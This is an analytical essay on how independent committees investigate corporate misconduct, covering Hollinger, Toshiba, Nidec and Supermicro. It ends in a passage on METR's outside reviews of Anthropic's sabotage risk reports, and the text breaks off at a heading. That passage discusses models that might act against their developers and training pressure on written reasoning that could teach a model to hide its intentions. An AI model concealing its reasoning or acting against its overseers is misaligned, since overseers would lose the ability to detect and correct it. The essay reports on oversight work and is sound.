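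In June 2010 the US Supreme Court, ruling in the cases of Black and Enron's Jeffrey Skilling, narrowed "honest services" fraud to schemes involving bribes or kickbacks. An appeals court then overturned Black's convictions over the $5.5 million because the jurors might have relied on the broader definition. It upheld one fraud conviction and the obstruction conviction. *SEC v. Black, et al*, a later document from the SEC's civil case, confirms that the surviving fraud conviction covered only the $600,000 in Paxton and Forum payments from April 2001. President Trump pardoned Black in 2019.

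The appeal did not depend on whether the February checks and agreements were backdated, so it gives little reason to doubt the committee's account of them. But the committee also concluded that Black and Radler "committed deliberate acts of fraud" in taking $10.25 million in November 2000, and the jury, which unlike the committee needed proof beyond reasonable doubt, did not convict Black of fraud over that money. Like the Mattel report, this one was stronger evidence of what happened to the money than of who was to blame.

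### Whether the investigators were independent

Breeden was the committee's counsel and also the person who would replace it as monitor. He would then have been continuing lawsuits he had helped to start, with little reason to tell the court that his own earlier work was wrong. An outsider might have noticed mistakes he had missed.

On the other hand, a new monitor would have needed months to absorb 750,000 pages, and Black could have used the delay to sell the company. Breeden could start immediately, which made him a sensible choice to guard against obstruction. If the monitor had been meant to guard against a bad report, the order should have named someone who had not worked on the investigation.

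Paris had a more obvious conflict. He became interim chief executive when Black resigned in November 2003, and interim chairman after the board removed Black two months later, while continuing to lead the committee. Hollinger International's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report, shows that in 2004 he earned about $1.7 million in salary and a $1.1 million bonus. Paris might have lost his job if the committee had cleared Black. The company stopped paying him committee fees once he joined management, and Savage and Seitz were not executives. But the rules for Barwick's committee in the 1970s would have excluded him, and he could have left the committee when he became interim chief executive.

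When the committee published its report, it was also suing Black and others on the company's behalf for $1.25 billion, including triple damages under racketeering law. The committee called Hollinger a "corporate kleptocracy" and wrote of a "ravenous appetite for cash". Hufstedler's report on Mattel had been much more restrained. Parts of the Hollinger report read like a lawyer's argument for one side, although the memos and payment records are persuasive without the insults.

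Black denied the allegations. The New York Sun's *Black Accused of Running a ‘Corporate Kleptocracy’* quotes a Ravelston statement that the report recycled exaggerated claims "laced with outright lies". Ravelston also said the report contained too many errors to address them all. This was a weak reply, because Ravelston could have addressed the most important ones. Black's lawyers made more specific arguments in Delaware, where Strine rejected them. Black's criminal appeal later gave him a stronger reason to object to the word "fraud", at least for the February payments.

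### The risk of a libel suit

Black also sued for libel. JURIST's *Hollinger looting lawsuit against former CEO Conrad Black to proceed* (2005) mentions a libel countersuit against the company's claims. In Ontario he sued ten of Hollinger International's directors, advisers and officers, including Breeden, over press releases and reports on the company's website that Canadian newspapers had repeated.

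The defendants asked the Ontario courts to stop the case, arguing that it had too little connection with the province and that an American court would be more suitable. In April 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected these arguments in *Breeden v. Black*. It reasoned that libel takes place where people read the statement, and that the defendants' statements had reached readers in Ontario, where Black had a reputation to protect. He had also limited his claim to damage to his reputation there. The Court did not decide whether anything in the reports was false or libelous, only where Black could sue.

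The location mattered because libel law in Ontario is stricter on publishers than in the US. In the US, a public figure must prove that a statement was false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. In Ontario, the publisher must prove that the statement was true or establish another defense. An American committee that posts its report online may therefore have to defend it under stricter foreign law. In this case, the investigators were still arguing about the proper court more than seven years after they had reported.

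This risk could make directors reluctant to serve on a committee or to name anyone. Black's case was unusually severe because he was wealthy, well known in Canada and willing to sue repeatedly. A company can agree in advance to pay the members' legal costs. The committee can also let the people it criticizes respond before publication, as Hufstedler did at Mattel. It can describe what the records show without calling anyone a thief, since a statement that Black received a backdated check for $2,612,500 is much easier to defend in court than an accusation of looting.

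## Toshiba, 2015: a published report on a restricted mandate

Japanese companies usually investigate themselves without a court order like Hollinger's. When a scandal breaks, the company hires a "third-party committee", made up mostly of lawyers and sometimes accountants, to establish what happened and recommend changes. Fukui (2021) writes in *Third-Party Committees and the De Facto Power of Soft Law* that no statute governs these committees, which exist only by contract with the company they investigate. Fukui considers them unique to Japan, although the American committees of the 1970s did much the same work. The main difference is that a Japanese committee depends on professional guidelines and public expectations, while Gulf's committee was backed by a judge.

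### What the guidelines require

The Japan Federation of Bar Associations, the national body for lawyers, published guidelines for third-party committees in 2010. *第三者委員会と資本市場の規律* (Kunihiro 2010), a paper for a workshop held by Japan's financial regulators, quotes their main provisions.

The guidelines bar anyone with an interest in the company from serving on the committee. The committee must work for all the company's stakeholders, regardless of who hired it. It alone drafts the report, and it must include findings that hurt the current managers. It may not show the company any part of the report before delivering it, a rule Hufstedler would have broken by sharing drafts at Mattel.

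The guidelines also call for a broad mandate that covers the misconduct, its background and motives, any similar cases, and the company's controls, governance and culture. A committee may report a suspicion it can't prove, as long as it states how strong the suspicion is. This helps investigators who, like Enron's committee, can't compel anyone to give evidence.

The company should normally publish the report without delay. If it withholds anything, it must give a specific reason, such as protecting trade secrets or personal privacy, or avoiding interference with an official investigation. It must also announce at the start what the committee will examine, who will receive the results and when. Kunihiro says publication is the part managers resist most.

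None of this is legally binding. Fukui warns that companies don't always follow the guidelines completely, which blurs the line between a third-party committee and an internal inquiry that managers direct. The Tokyo Stock Exchange adds some pressure. Its guidance referred companies to the guidelines, as the president of the Japanese Institute of Certified Public Accountants pointed out in *不適切な会計処理に係る第三者委員会への対応について* (2013), a notice to the institute's members. But the company under suspicion still chooses the committee's members and agrees the mandate with them.

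Fukui also sees a possible drawback to strict independence, because a committee of complete outsiders may struggle to get employees to cooperate, and including insiders might help it investigate more thoroughly. Toshiba, a Japanese conglomerate with products ranging from laptops to nuclear reactors, tried both kinds of committee in 2015.

### Toshiba's two committees

Toshiba set up its first committee in April 2015. According to the law firm Goodwin, the members were Toshiba's chairman, a member of the board's audit committee, two employees from the legal and audit departments, an outside lawyer and an outside auditor. The committee found improper accounting on construction contracts, and Toshiba announced on May 8 that a committee of outsiders only would take over.

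The new committee started work on May 15. Its chairman was Koichi Ueda, a former head of the Tokyo High Public Prosecutors Office, and its other members were lawyers and accountants. It inherited the first committee's evidence. According to Toshiba's *第三者委員会の調査報告書全文の公表及び当社の今後の対応並びに経営責任の明確化についてのお知らせ* (2015), the filing that contained the full report, the company asked it to examine four areas:

1. How Toshiba recorded revenue and costs on long construction contracts.
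2. When the television business recorded its expenses.
3. How the semiconductor business valued its unsold chips.
4. How the personal computer business accounted for sales of parts.

The mandate originally covered only the first area, construction contracts. ITWeb reported in May that Toshiba was adding the other three. At that time, Toshiba expected to reduce its reported profits by at least ¥50 billion ($415 million) over three years. The committee found that Toshiba had overstated its pre-tax profit by ¥151.8 billion ($1.22 billion) between fiscal 2008 and 2014. This figure was larger than Toshiba's estimate partly because it covered more years, but a committee confined to construction contracts would also have missed the overstatements in the other three areas.

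Ueda's committee delivered its report on July 20, just over two months after it began. Toshiba published a summary the same day and the full text the next day, after removing trade secrets and personal information. The committee held its own press conference two hours after the company's, so journalists could question the investigators.

Hisao Tanaka, Toshiba's president, resigned on July 21, along with his two predecessors, Norio Sasaki and Atsutoshi Nishida, who were still at the company as vice chairman and adviser. In all, eight directors left the board, including the head of its audit committee. Appointing outsiders evidently did not protect the people who were in charge of Toshiba at the time.

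Masashi Muromachi, who as chairman had been one of the insiders on the first committee, became interim president. Like Paris at Hollinger, he took over from someone under investigation. A separate committee then considered whether executives were legally liable. Goodwin records that Toshiba investigated 98 people and sued five of them in November.

### How a laptop part became a profit

The committee found that Tanaka and Sasaki had known about the overstatement. It described a corporate culture that "avoided going against superiors' wishes", Ando reported for Reuters. Headquarters set profit targets known as "challenges" and pushed harder for them as business got worse. Employees who could not sell enough to meet a target could still meet it by changing when they recorded profits and losses.

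In its computer business, for example, Toshiba bought parts and sold them to the outside manufacturers that assembled its laptops. It charged them an inflated "masking price", which concealed what it had paid its suppliers. *Corporate Governance*, an article on the website Nippon.com, puts this price at almost five times the cost of the parts.

Suppose Toshiba bought the parts for one laptop for ¥10,000 and sold them to a manufacturer for ¥50,000. It immediately recorded the ¥40,000 difference as a reduction in its own costs, which raised its profit. The manufacturer then charged ¥5,000 for assembly and sold the finished laptop back to Toshiba for ¥55,000. If Toshiba sold it to a customer for ¥20,000, it recorded a loss of ¥35,000. The two entries added up to the correct profit of ¥5,000, but Toshiba recorded the gain first and might not record the loss until a later quarter.

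Toshiba could therefore raise its profit in a bad quarter by making manufacturers take more parts than they needed just before the quarter ended. At these prices, parts for 100,000 extra laptops would add ¥4 billion to the quarter's profit. The following quarters would start ¥4 billion behind, and the easiest way to make up the difference was to sell the manufacturers still more parts.

A committee can uncover this kind of misreporting fairly easily once it looks in the right business, because invoices and parts inventories show what happened. The value of a whole company depends much more on opinion.

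### The question about Westinghouse

Toshiba had bought Westinghouse, an American builder of nuclear power plants, in 2006 for $5.4 billion, about three times what analysts had estimated the year before. When a company pays more for a business than the business's net assets are worth, it records the difference as an asset called goodwill. If the business's prospects get worse, the company may have to reduce the goodwill and report a loss. The size of that loss depends heavily on forecasts of future sales and profits, which the company's own managers prepare.

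None of the four areas in the committee's mandate covered the value of Westinghouse. The committee examined individual construction contracts in Toshiba's power business, but a company can record its contracts correctly and still be worth far less than its owner claims. The omission was serious because the committee had found that top executives pressed their staff for better numbers, and Westinghouse was a very large asset whose value they could influence.

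The committee soon drew criticism. FPCJ's *Toshiba Accounting Scandal* (2015), a digest of Japanese magazine articles, includes one by Nobuo Gohara with the charge in its title that the committee had "completely missed the root of the problem". In another, the journalist Hiroshi Kawabata traces the scandal to the purchase of Westinghouse.

In November 2015, four months after the committee reported, Toshiba acknowledged that Westinghouse had written down its assets by about $1.3 billion in fiscal 2012 and 2013. Toshiba had recorded no matching loss in its group accounts because it judged that its nuclear business as a whole was still worth at least its recorded value. Accounting rules may have allowed that judgment, but Toshiba had not told investors about it, and an independent committee could have tested it.

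Much larger losses followed. Reuters' *This Is Why Toshiba Shares Are Tanking Again on Friday* (2017) reported that Toshiba had warned of a $6.2 billion writedown in its US nuclear business. AFP's *S&P cuts troubled Toshiba's credit rating* (2017) put the writedown at more than ¥700 billion, over four times the overstatement the committee had found. Toshiba also delayed its results to investigate claims that Westinghouse executives had put "inappropriate pressure" on the division's accounts.

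Much of the loss came from a construction company that Westinghouse bought at the end of 2015, after Ueda's committee had finished, so the writedown doesn't prove that Toshiba's accounts were wrong by ¥700 billion that year. But the committee could have examined Toshiba's forecasts for Westinghouse, which would have given investors an independent opinion of them before the losses arrived.

The narrow mandate can reasonably be defended, because valuing a nuclear business with projects on several continents might have taken many months, and Toshiba could not publish its annual accounts until the committee had reported. A company in that position could commission a first report on the known problems and a second on the largest estimates in its accounts. At a minimum, the committee could list the major assets it had not examined. Toshiba published the four areas the committee covered, so a careful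 reader could work out that the committee had not examined Westinghouse's value, but most readers would not have known to look for it.

Shareholders can also set the mandate, as Toshiba's did in March 2021 when they voted to appoint three lawyers under Japan's Companies Act to investigate whether the company had run its 2020 shareholders' meeting fairly. Toshiba's *会社法第316条第2項に定める株式会社の業務及び財産の状況を調査する者による調査報告書受領のお知らせ* (2021), which published their report, shows that they could examine anything they considered necessary to answer that question. According to BNN Bloomberg, they concluded that Toshiba had worked with the trade ministry on a plan to stop some shareholders from exercising their rights. Managers accused of interfering with a vote would have had little reason to set such a broad mandate themselves.

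### Grading the reports

In 2014, lawyers and scholars in Japan formed a private group, the Third-Party Committee Report Rating Committee, which chooses prominent reports and grades them. Its members, who include Kunihiro, each read the published text and judge it largely by the standards in the bar federation's guidelines, such as the investigating committee's independence, the breadth of its mandate and how well it explained the causes. Each member then publishes a grade from A to D, or F for a failing report, with reasons.

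No member gave Toshiba's report an A or a B, and some failed it. Among other things, they objected that it did not examine Westinghouse.

This method costs little and needs no cooperation from the company, and separate grades show where the experts disagree. It works well for faults visible in the text, such as a gap in the mandate. It can't detect a false statement that the investigators themselves believed, because the graders see none of the underlying evidence. The grades also come too late to change the investigation. They probably have more effect on later investigations, because lawyers who hope to serve on other committees have a reputation to protect.

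### Nidec, 2025–2026

A more recent investigation at Nidec, a large maker of electric motors, went much further into the causes. An internal inquiry into a payment of about ¥200 million ($1.4 million) at a Chinese subsidiary had raised the broader suspicion that group companies were choosing when to write down doubtful assets and that senior managers knew. Nidec appointed a third-party committee on September 3, 2025. Its shares fell a record 22 percent the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Nidec Shares Sink 22% on Fears of Systemic Accounting Issues* (2025).

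The three members worked under the bar federation's guidelines. They interviewed 337 people, many more than once, had specialists search the electronic records of 129 people, and set up a hotline for employees. They delivered their main report in February 2026 and a supplement in April. Nidec's *Announcement Regarding Receipt of the Third-Party Committee's Investigation Report (Final Report)* (2026) contains a nineteen-page English summary.

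The committee found that the improper accounting had inflated operating profit by ¥166.4 billion up to June 2025. Like Toshiba's committee, it blamed targets that business units could not realistically meet. Nidec's founder, Shigenobu Nagamori, set these targets based on the growth investors expected. Managers treated any operating profit margin below 10 percent as a "loss". The Japan News' *Fraud at Nidec* (2026) quotes Nagamori telling executives who fell short, "You should be ashamed of yourselves."

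Nidec's units had accumulated assets of doubtful value, such as products they were unlikely to sell. Employees called these assets "legacy liabilities". In fiscal 2022 a new finance chief asked the units to report them honestly and promised that the cost of writing them down would not count against the units' performance. The units reported more than ¥160 billion. But the finance chief and Nagamori had agreed that the year's operating profit must not fall below ¥100 billion, so Nidec wrote down only about ¥56.6 billion. The units had to write down the remaining ¥100 billion or so in later years out of their own profits, while still meeting their targets, and some of the assets stayed on the books for longer than accounting rules allowed.

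The committee also explained why nobody had stopped this. Nidec had an unusually strong internal audit department, which investigated improper accounting year after year. But when a subsidiary's manager blamed pressure from headquarters, the department deleted the remark from the interview record. A partner at Nidec's outside auditor, PwC Kyoto, had added comments to such records and edited one to make a profit commitment look like the subsidiary president's own plan. The auditor's successor firm replied that the partner had been trying to clear up an inconsistency quickly and had also called for a search of electronic records to rule out pressure from headquarters. The outside directors told the committee that they had known about the ambitious targets but had not known the targets were unrealistic.

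The committee found no evidence that Nagamori had ordered the false accounting. It concluded that he had condoned some of it, because he knew employees were correcting certain errors gradually when they should have corrected them at once. It also concluded that he bore the greatest responsibility. The committee carefully separated what he ordered, what he knew and what his targets caused, so a reader can accept one finding and doubt another. Nagamori resigned as honorary chairman, and four other executives also stepped down.

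The report had official consequences even though no court had ordered the investigation. The Tokyo Stock Exchange had already put Nidec on its special alert list, which required the company to submit an improvement plan and can lead to delisting. On April 30, 2026, the exchange cited the committee's final report when it took action against Nidec for undermining investors' confidence in the market (Tokyo Stock Exchange, 2026). An exchange can therefore provide part of the fallback that a consent decree provides in the US, although its main threat, delisting, would also hurt the shareholders it is supposed to protect.

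Even this wide inquiry left important matters to other committees. It concentrated on the period from fiscal 2020 and looked further back only where the committee thought it necessary. In October the Financial Times' *Nidec founder shut down call for accounting probe in 2017, report finds* (2026) reported that a later independent committee found Nagamori had neglected his duties by not telling the board about the call for a probe. Another committee investigated product quality and found falsified test results at several sites. dpa-AFX's *Nidec Discloses Investigation Committee Report On Quality-Related Misconduct At Production Sites* notes that this committee found the same high-pressure culture as the accounting investigation had.

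As at Toshiba, the committee's total left out the largest sum. Nidec said in April that it would have to review about ¥250 billion of goodwill and other long-term assets, mainly in its automotive business, and it did that review itself. By late September it expected a bigger loss, and Jiji Press' *Nidec Eyeing Management Shake-Up after Scandals* (2026) relayed a magazine report that the loss could reach about ¥1 trillion, six times the overstated operating profit. Some of that loss could reflect new forecasts rather than past misreporting. Nidec announced on September 30 that its auditor had declined to give an opinion on its accounts for the year to March 2026. More than a year after the committee began work, investors still had no audited figures to replace the false ones, although they had a convincing explanation of how Nidec had produced them.

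## Supermicro, 2024–2026: a clearance published only in summary

Toshiba's shareholders could read almost everything their committee wrote, but shareholders in Supermicro, a California company that builds servers for AI, were given only a summary. In December 2024 the company announced that a special committee had found no evidence of misconduct. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged one of Supermicro's founders with conspiring to divert servers to China, in a scheme that allegedly began before the committee existed.

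### The auditor leaves

Nasdaq had already temporarily delisted Supermicro in 2018 for failing to file financial reports, according to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. In 2020 the company paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC case about its accounts for fiscal 2014 to 2017, without admitting or denying the allegations.

In late July 2024, Supermicro's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), told the board's audit committee that it was concerned about the company's governance, transparency and internal controls over financial reporting. In response, the board formed a special committee, which it announced on August 30. Three days before that announcement, Hindenburg Research, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), had published *Super Micro*, which alleged accounting problems, undisclosed deals with related companies and breaches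 of export controls.

The special committee had one member, Susie Giordano, an experienced lawyer. She joined the board in August 2024 to lead the investigation, so she had played no part in the events she was examining. But the existing directors had appointed her, and the committee had no other member who could disagree with her. Enron's committee had three members, who could at least divide responsibility for the conclusions when one of them had a conflict.

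Supermicro's *Form 8-K* (2024), which announced the result, shows that the committee gave EY its interim findings on October 2. EY's resignation letter is dated October 24, so the auditor had heard those findings before it left. The committee later concluded that the facts did not support EY's resignation or its reasons. EY and the committee disagreed about whether to trust the company's managers, and outsiders could read only a short account of each side.

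### Nine million documents

Supermicro announced the committee's final findings on December 2, 2024. The committee had investigated for a little over three months, with help from the law firm Cooley and the forensic accountants Secretariat Advisors. The investigators collected over 9 million documents from 89 people, interviewed 68 current and former employees, managers, advisers and directors, and met two former auditors, EY and Deloitte.

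These numbers are large even compared with Hollinger's 750,000 pages, but they are little evidence of how carefully anyone looked. The lawyers spent over 9,000 hours on the review and the accountants over 2,500. If they had done nothing but read, they would have had about five seconds for each document. They must have used software to find the documents worth reading, as most large investigations do, so the result depended heavily on what they searched for, which Supermicro didn't publish.

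The summary gave more detail about the accounting tests. The committee examined 52 sales made between April 2023 and June 2024, including two that EY had singled out. It focused on sales that looked risky, such as very large ones and those to customers who bought heavily at the end of a quarter. It checked orders, shipping documents and payments, and did not disagree with any of the company's decisions about when to record revenue.

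The committee did find lapses at Supermicro, which had rehired nine people who resigned after a 2017 investigation into its sales practices and had not always enforced the restrictions placed on them. In June 2024 it had also made its former finance chief a consultant without telling EY first. The committee held the current finance chief, David Weigand, mainly responsible for these lapses but found no bad faith. It recommended that the company replace him as soon as practicable and appoint a general counsel and a separate compliance chief. The board adopted every recommendation, but Weigand was still in his job in August 2026.

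Supermicro's shares rose as much as 22.5 percent that morning, according to Wollman and Ford (2024) in *Super Micro finds no evidence of fraud; will replace CFO*, and Tech Monitor put the gain for the day at 29 percent.

Analysts at JPMorgan, quoted by NBC Miami, were more cautious and wanted to know whether BDO, the new auditor, would accept the committee's findings or do its own review. In February 2025 Supermicro (2025) filed its overdue accounts without restating any earlier ones, so the accounting part of the clearance has held up so far.

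### What the committee said about exports

The US restricts exports to China of its most advanced AI chips and servers that contain them. It also restricts exports to Russia, where Hindenburg claimed Supermicro's products had ended up. Data Center Dynamics' *Supermicro says it found no evidence of fraud or misconduct* puts the value of those alleged shipments at $210 million.

The committee reviewed eleven export transactions that EY had noted, along with some of Hindenburg's allegations. It asked whether each transaction had complied with US export law at the time of shipment. It examined sales data and made what Supermicro called a "targeted" search of emails and documents from 34 people. It also "relied in part" on work that outside lawyers had done in the company's ordinary compliance process, and on a recent export review by different outside lawyers.

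From this, Supermicro reported three conclusions:

1. The committee "did not see any evidence" that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls, or had known that products might be diverted to a prohibited customer or place.
2. It did not identify any sales or shipments to Russia that broke the laws in force when the products were shipped.
3. It concluded that "it appears" the company had a reasonable program for complying with export rules.

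The first conclusion is much broader than the evidence described. A review of eleven transactions can show whether those eleven were legal, but the conclusion covers everyone at the company and all of its products. Although its wording is strictly limited to what the committee saw, an investor reading it quickly would probably have understood that nobody at Supermicro was diverting servers.

### The charges of March 2026

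On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, senior vice president and director of Supermicro. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not charge the company. Supermicro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies.

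The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how the scheme allegedly worked. Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for their own use. Supermicro delivered the servers, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The conspirators and the buyer's executives gave Supermicro false documents naming the Southeast Asian company as the final user.

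The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks in April and May 2025, but they do not say exactly how much of the rest did. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the alleged front company provided one in every twenty dollars Supermicro earned over the two years.

Supermicro's compliance staff went to check the servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the conspirators had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They later used some of these replicas to prepare for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial number labels onto them.

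Supermicro's shares lost a third of their value the day after the indictment became public. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, as reported in Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial is due to start in March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, under a deal with prosecutors. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027. His plea is strong evidence that a smuggling conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish whether Liaw or Chang belonged to it.

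The investigation is also continuing. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reported in early December that prosecutors had asked Nvidia, which designs the chips, for information about the alleged diversion of Supermicro's products. Nvidia is a witness in that inquiry, which may end without further charges.

### Do the charges contradict the clearance?

The charges don't prove that the committee got anything wrong. The National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues* (2026) points out that the 2024 review was largely about possible shipments to Russia, while the charges concern servers that another company sent on to China. The best-documented shipments took place in spring 2025, months after the committee had finished, and the inspection with the replicas came after that.

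But the timing doesn't excuse everything. The indictment dates the start of the scheme to about October 2023, and the front company was buying servers in 2024. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, notes that Liaw rejoined the board in December 2023 and stayed until the day of the indictment. If the charges are true, a member of the board that appointed Giordano and received her recommendations was helping to divert servers while the committee investigated. The committee's sentence about what it "did not see" would still be accurate, but investors would have been falsely reassured by it.

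An honest committee might have missed such a scheme. Prosecutors say that the conspirators used encrypted messaging apps, which a search of company email would not normally cover, and that the false documents were meant to fool Supermicro's own compliance process. The committee relied partly on lawyers who worked within that process, so it may have accepted conclusions based on the same false documents. Supermicro's description of the interviews does not mention any customers, although they were the obvious people to ask where the servers were.

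The small number of transactions was another weakness. If one export shipment in twenty was going to a front company, a random sample of eleven would contain none of those shipments 57 percent of the time. These eleven were not random, since EY had picked them, and they may have involved quite different customers.

The 52 sales in the accounting test could have included one to the front company, because the committee favored large sales. But that test was about revenue, and Supermicro could correctly record a sale if the customer ordered, received and paid for the servers, even if they were in China a month later.

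### How much "no evidence" tells an investor

A clearance is stronger evidence the more likely the search was to detect wrongdoing. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies under similar suspicion have an employee who is diverting products. A search that detects 90 percent of such schemes will miss two of them and clear 82 companies, so the chance that a cleared company has a scheme is about 2 percent. A search that detects only 10 percent will miss 18 and clear 98, so the chance is about 18 percent, down from 20 percent before the search. Investors learn almost nothing from the second search, but a company cleared by either search can truthfully announce that it found no evidence.

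Supermicro gave readers some basis for judging the committee's search of the accounts. It disclosed the number of sales, the period, how the committee had chosen the sales and which documents it had checked. On exports, it disclosed the number of transactions and that EY had noted them, but not the customers, countries, products or dates. Readers also couldn't tell how much of the conclusion came from the committee's own work and how much from the earlier legal reviews.

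The finding would have been more useful if the committee had stated the limits of its review. It could have written, for example, that it had checked eleven shipments but had not tried to trace servers sold to distributors or data centers in Southeast Asia, and so had no opinion on whether any of those servers had reached China. If it did trace them, that would also have been useful to know.

### The second investigation

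Supermicro's independent directors started a new investigation after the indictment. The company announced it on April 7, 2026, and named two directors to lead it: Scott Angel, who had joined the board in 2025, and Tally Liu, who chaired the audit committee. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in the consultants AlixPartners.

Angel had joined after the first investigation, so he had no earlier clearance to defend. He had spent nearly four decades at Deloitte, which used to audit Supermicro, though he may not have worked on its accounts. Liu's position was more awkward because the investigation also had to cover the reliability of the company's financial statements, which his own committee was responsible for overseeing.

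The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and those of "a selection" of other customers who had bought restricted products. These transactions matched the suspicion much better than the eleven shipments of 2024. On August 20, 2026, Supermicro (2026) announced that the investigators had found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known about the alleged scheme or any actual diversion, or that the alleged diversion made the company's past accounts unreliable. It also said they had not found that the company "directly sold" restricted products to "known" restricted parties or places.

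The first of these findings does not cover Liaw, because he was no longer in senior management. The alleged scheme used an intermediary that claimed to be the final user, so the finding about direct sales to known parties does not cover it. Everything in the indictment could therefore be true without contradicting the announcement. The findings may still be correct and important, since investors wanted to know whether Charles Liang, the chief executive and Liaw's co-founder, had been involved. But the announcement did not say whether the investigators thought the servers had gone to China.

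It also contained less detail than the one in 2024. Supermicro did not say how many people the investigators had interviewed, how many documents they had read or how many customers were in the selection. The company said it had dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development and taken action against others, all for breaking company policies or its code of conduct, but it did not say what they had done. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein told Gerut that the company had basically said "nothing to see here".

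Four days later, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the illegal export of servers made by Supermicro. CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* reports that two of them worked for Supermicro and one for Nvidia. The group allegedly smuggled 74 servers to China, 50 through Indonesia and eight through Japan, and the authorities seized another 56 at the border. Two of the nine had confessed. Supermicro said in The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* that it was cooperating with the Taiwanese authorities and was not a target of their investigation.

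This case is far smaller than the American one, and most of the accusations are unproven. It doesn't contradict a statement about senior management. But Taiwan had detained Supermicro employees for questioning in July, and the August announcement did not mention them or say whether the investigators had examined these sales.

### What readers of a full report could have judged

The Form 8-K of December 2024 referred to findings in "the Special Committee's report", but Supermicro attached only a press release. The report itself would have helped readers answer several questions.

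| What Supermicro published in 2024 | What a full report could have let readers judge |
|---|---|
| The committee reviewed eleven export transactions noted by EY | Whether any involved AI chips or Southeast Asia, and how much of the export business they represented |
| It searched the emails and documents of 34 people | Whether Liaw and the Taiwan sales office were included, and what the investigators searched for |
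| It relied in part on other lawyers' work | Which customers those lawyers had checked, and whether anyone had confirmed where the servers were |
| The company had reasonable grounds for rehiring certain people | Who the nine were, and what restrictions applied to each |
| The facts did not support EY's conclusions | Which facts had worried EY, and how the committee had answered them |

The row on rehiring may matter more than it first seemed. Liaw left Supermicro during the earlier accounting affair and returned as a consultant in May 2021, so he could have been one of the nine. If he was, the committee considered the return of the man prosecutors now accuse of leading the scheme, and investors would want to know what it asked about him.

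A full report would probably not have exposed the alleged smuggling, because the committee apparently didn't know about it, but it would have shown what nobody had checked. An analyst who saw that the eleven shipments did not involve large buyers in Southeast Asia could have asked the company about those buyers in December 2024, before the $510 million worth of servers left for China.

Supermicro had some respectable reasons to hold the report back. CFO Dive notes that the company had received subpoenas in late 2024, including from the Department of Justice. A detailed report could have interfered with a criminal investigation, given shareholders' lawyers material for a lawsuit, revealed customers' names, or shown smugglers how to avoid the company's checks. These are arguments for removing particular passages, but they don't justify withholding the list of countries and product types that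 the committee examined, which would have been of very little use to a smuggler.

Readers also had to trust the company's choice of words. The committee had been investigating the integrity of senior management, and Liang, the most senior manager, signed the Form 8-K. The summary may have been faithful to what Giordano wrote, but Supermicro could have made that easier to believe by publishing her conclusions in her own words, with her signature.

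## Anthropic, 2025–2026: outside reviews of a developer's own risk reports

Supermicro wrote the only public account of what its investigators had found. Since 2025, Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, has let an outside body publish its own opinion of the company's reports on the dangers of its models. The reviewers work for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. They read the reports together with material the public can't see.

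By November 5, 2026, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and one investigation of its own. METR faces the same basic problem as special review committees, because insiders hold the evidence, but it is not such a committee. It did not begin with a suspicion of misconduct, has no subpoena power, and sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it.

### The practice run of October 2025

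Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described the first report as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose. They judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developer's intentions and help cause a catastrophe.

METR spent about ten weeks on its review. The *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what METR received, including the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team and sample data from safety tests. METR wrote down the assumptions its opinion would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentations. This was a sensible precaution, but METR had managed to interview only one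 employee by the time it published.

METR's questions led Anthropic to correct one of its answers. Claude can write out its reasoning before it acts, which may let people spot bad intentions. If developers penalize a model for what it writes there, it may learn to hide its intentions without giving them up. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, but Anthropic might never have noticed it if METR hadn't asked.

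METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models. Effective compute measures how much computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its methods. Anthropic supplied the estimates at METR's request, along with some of the reasoning behind them. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

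METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review contained six significant objections and seventeen minor ones. The published version contained three significant objections and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had changed its report in response. The changes improved the report, but the public couldn't see most of what had been wrong with Anthropic's first draft.

### Two versions in March 2026

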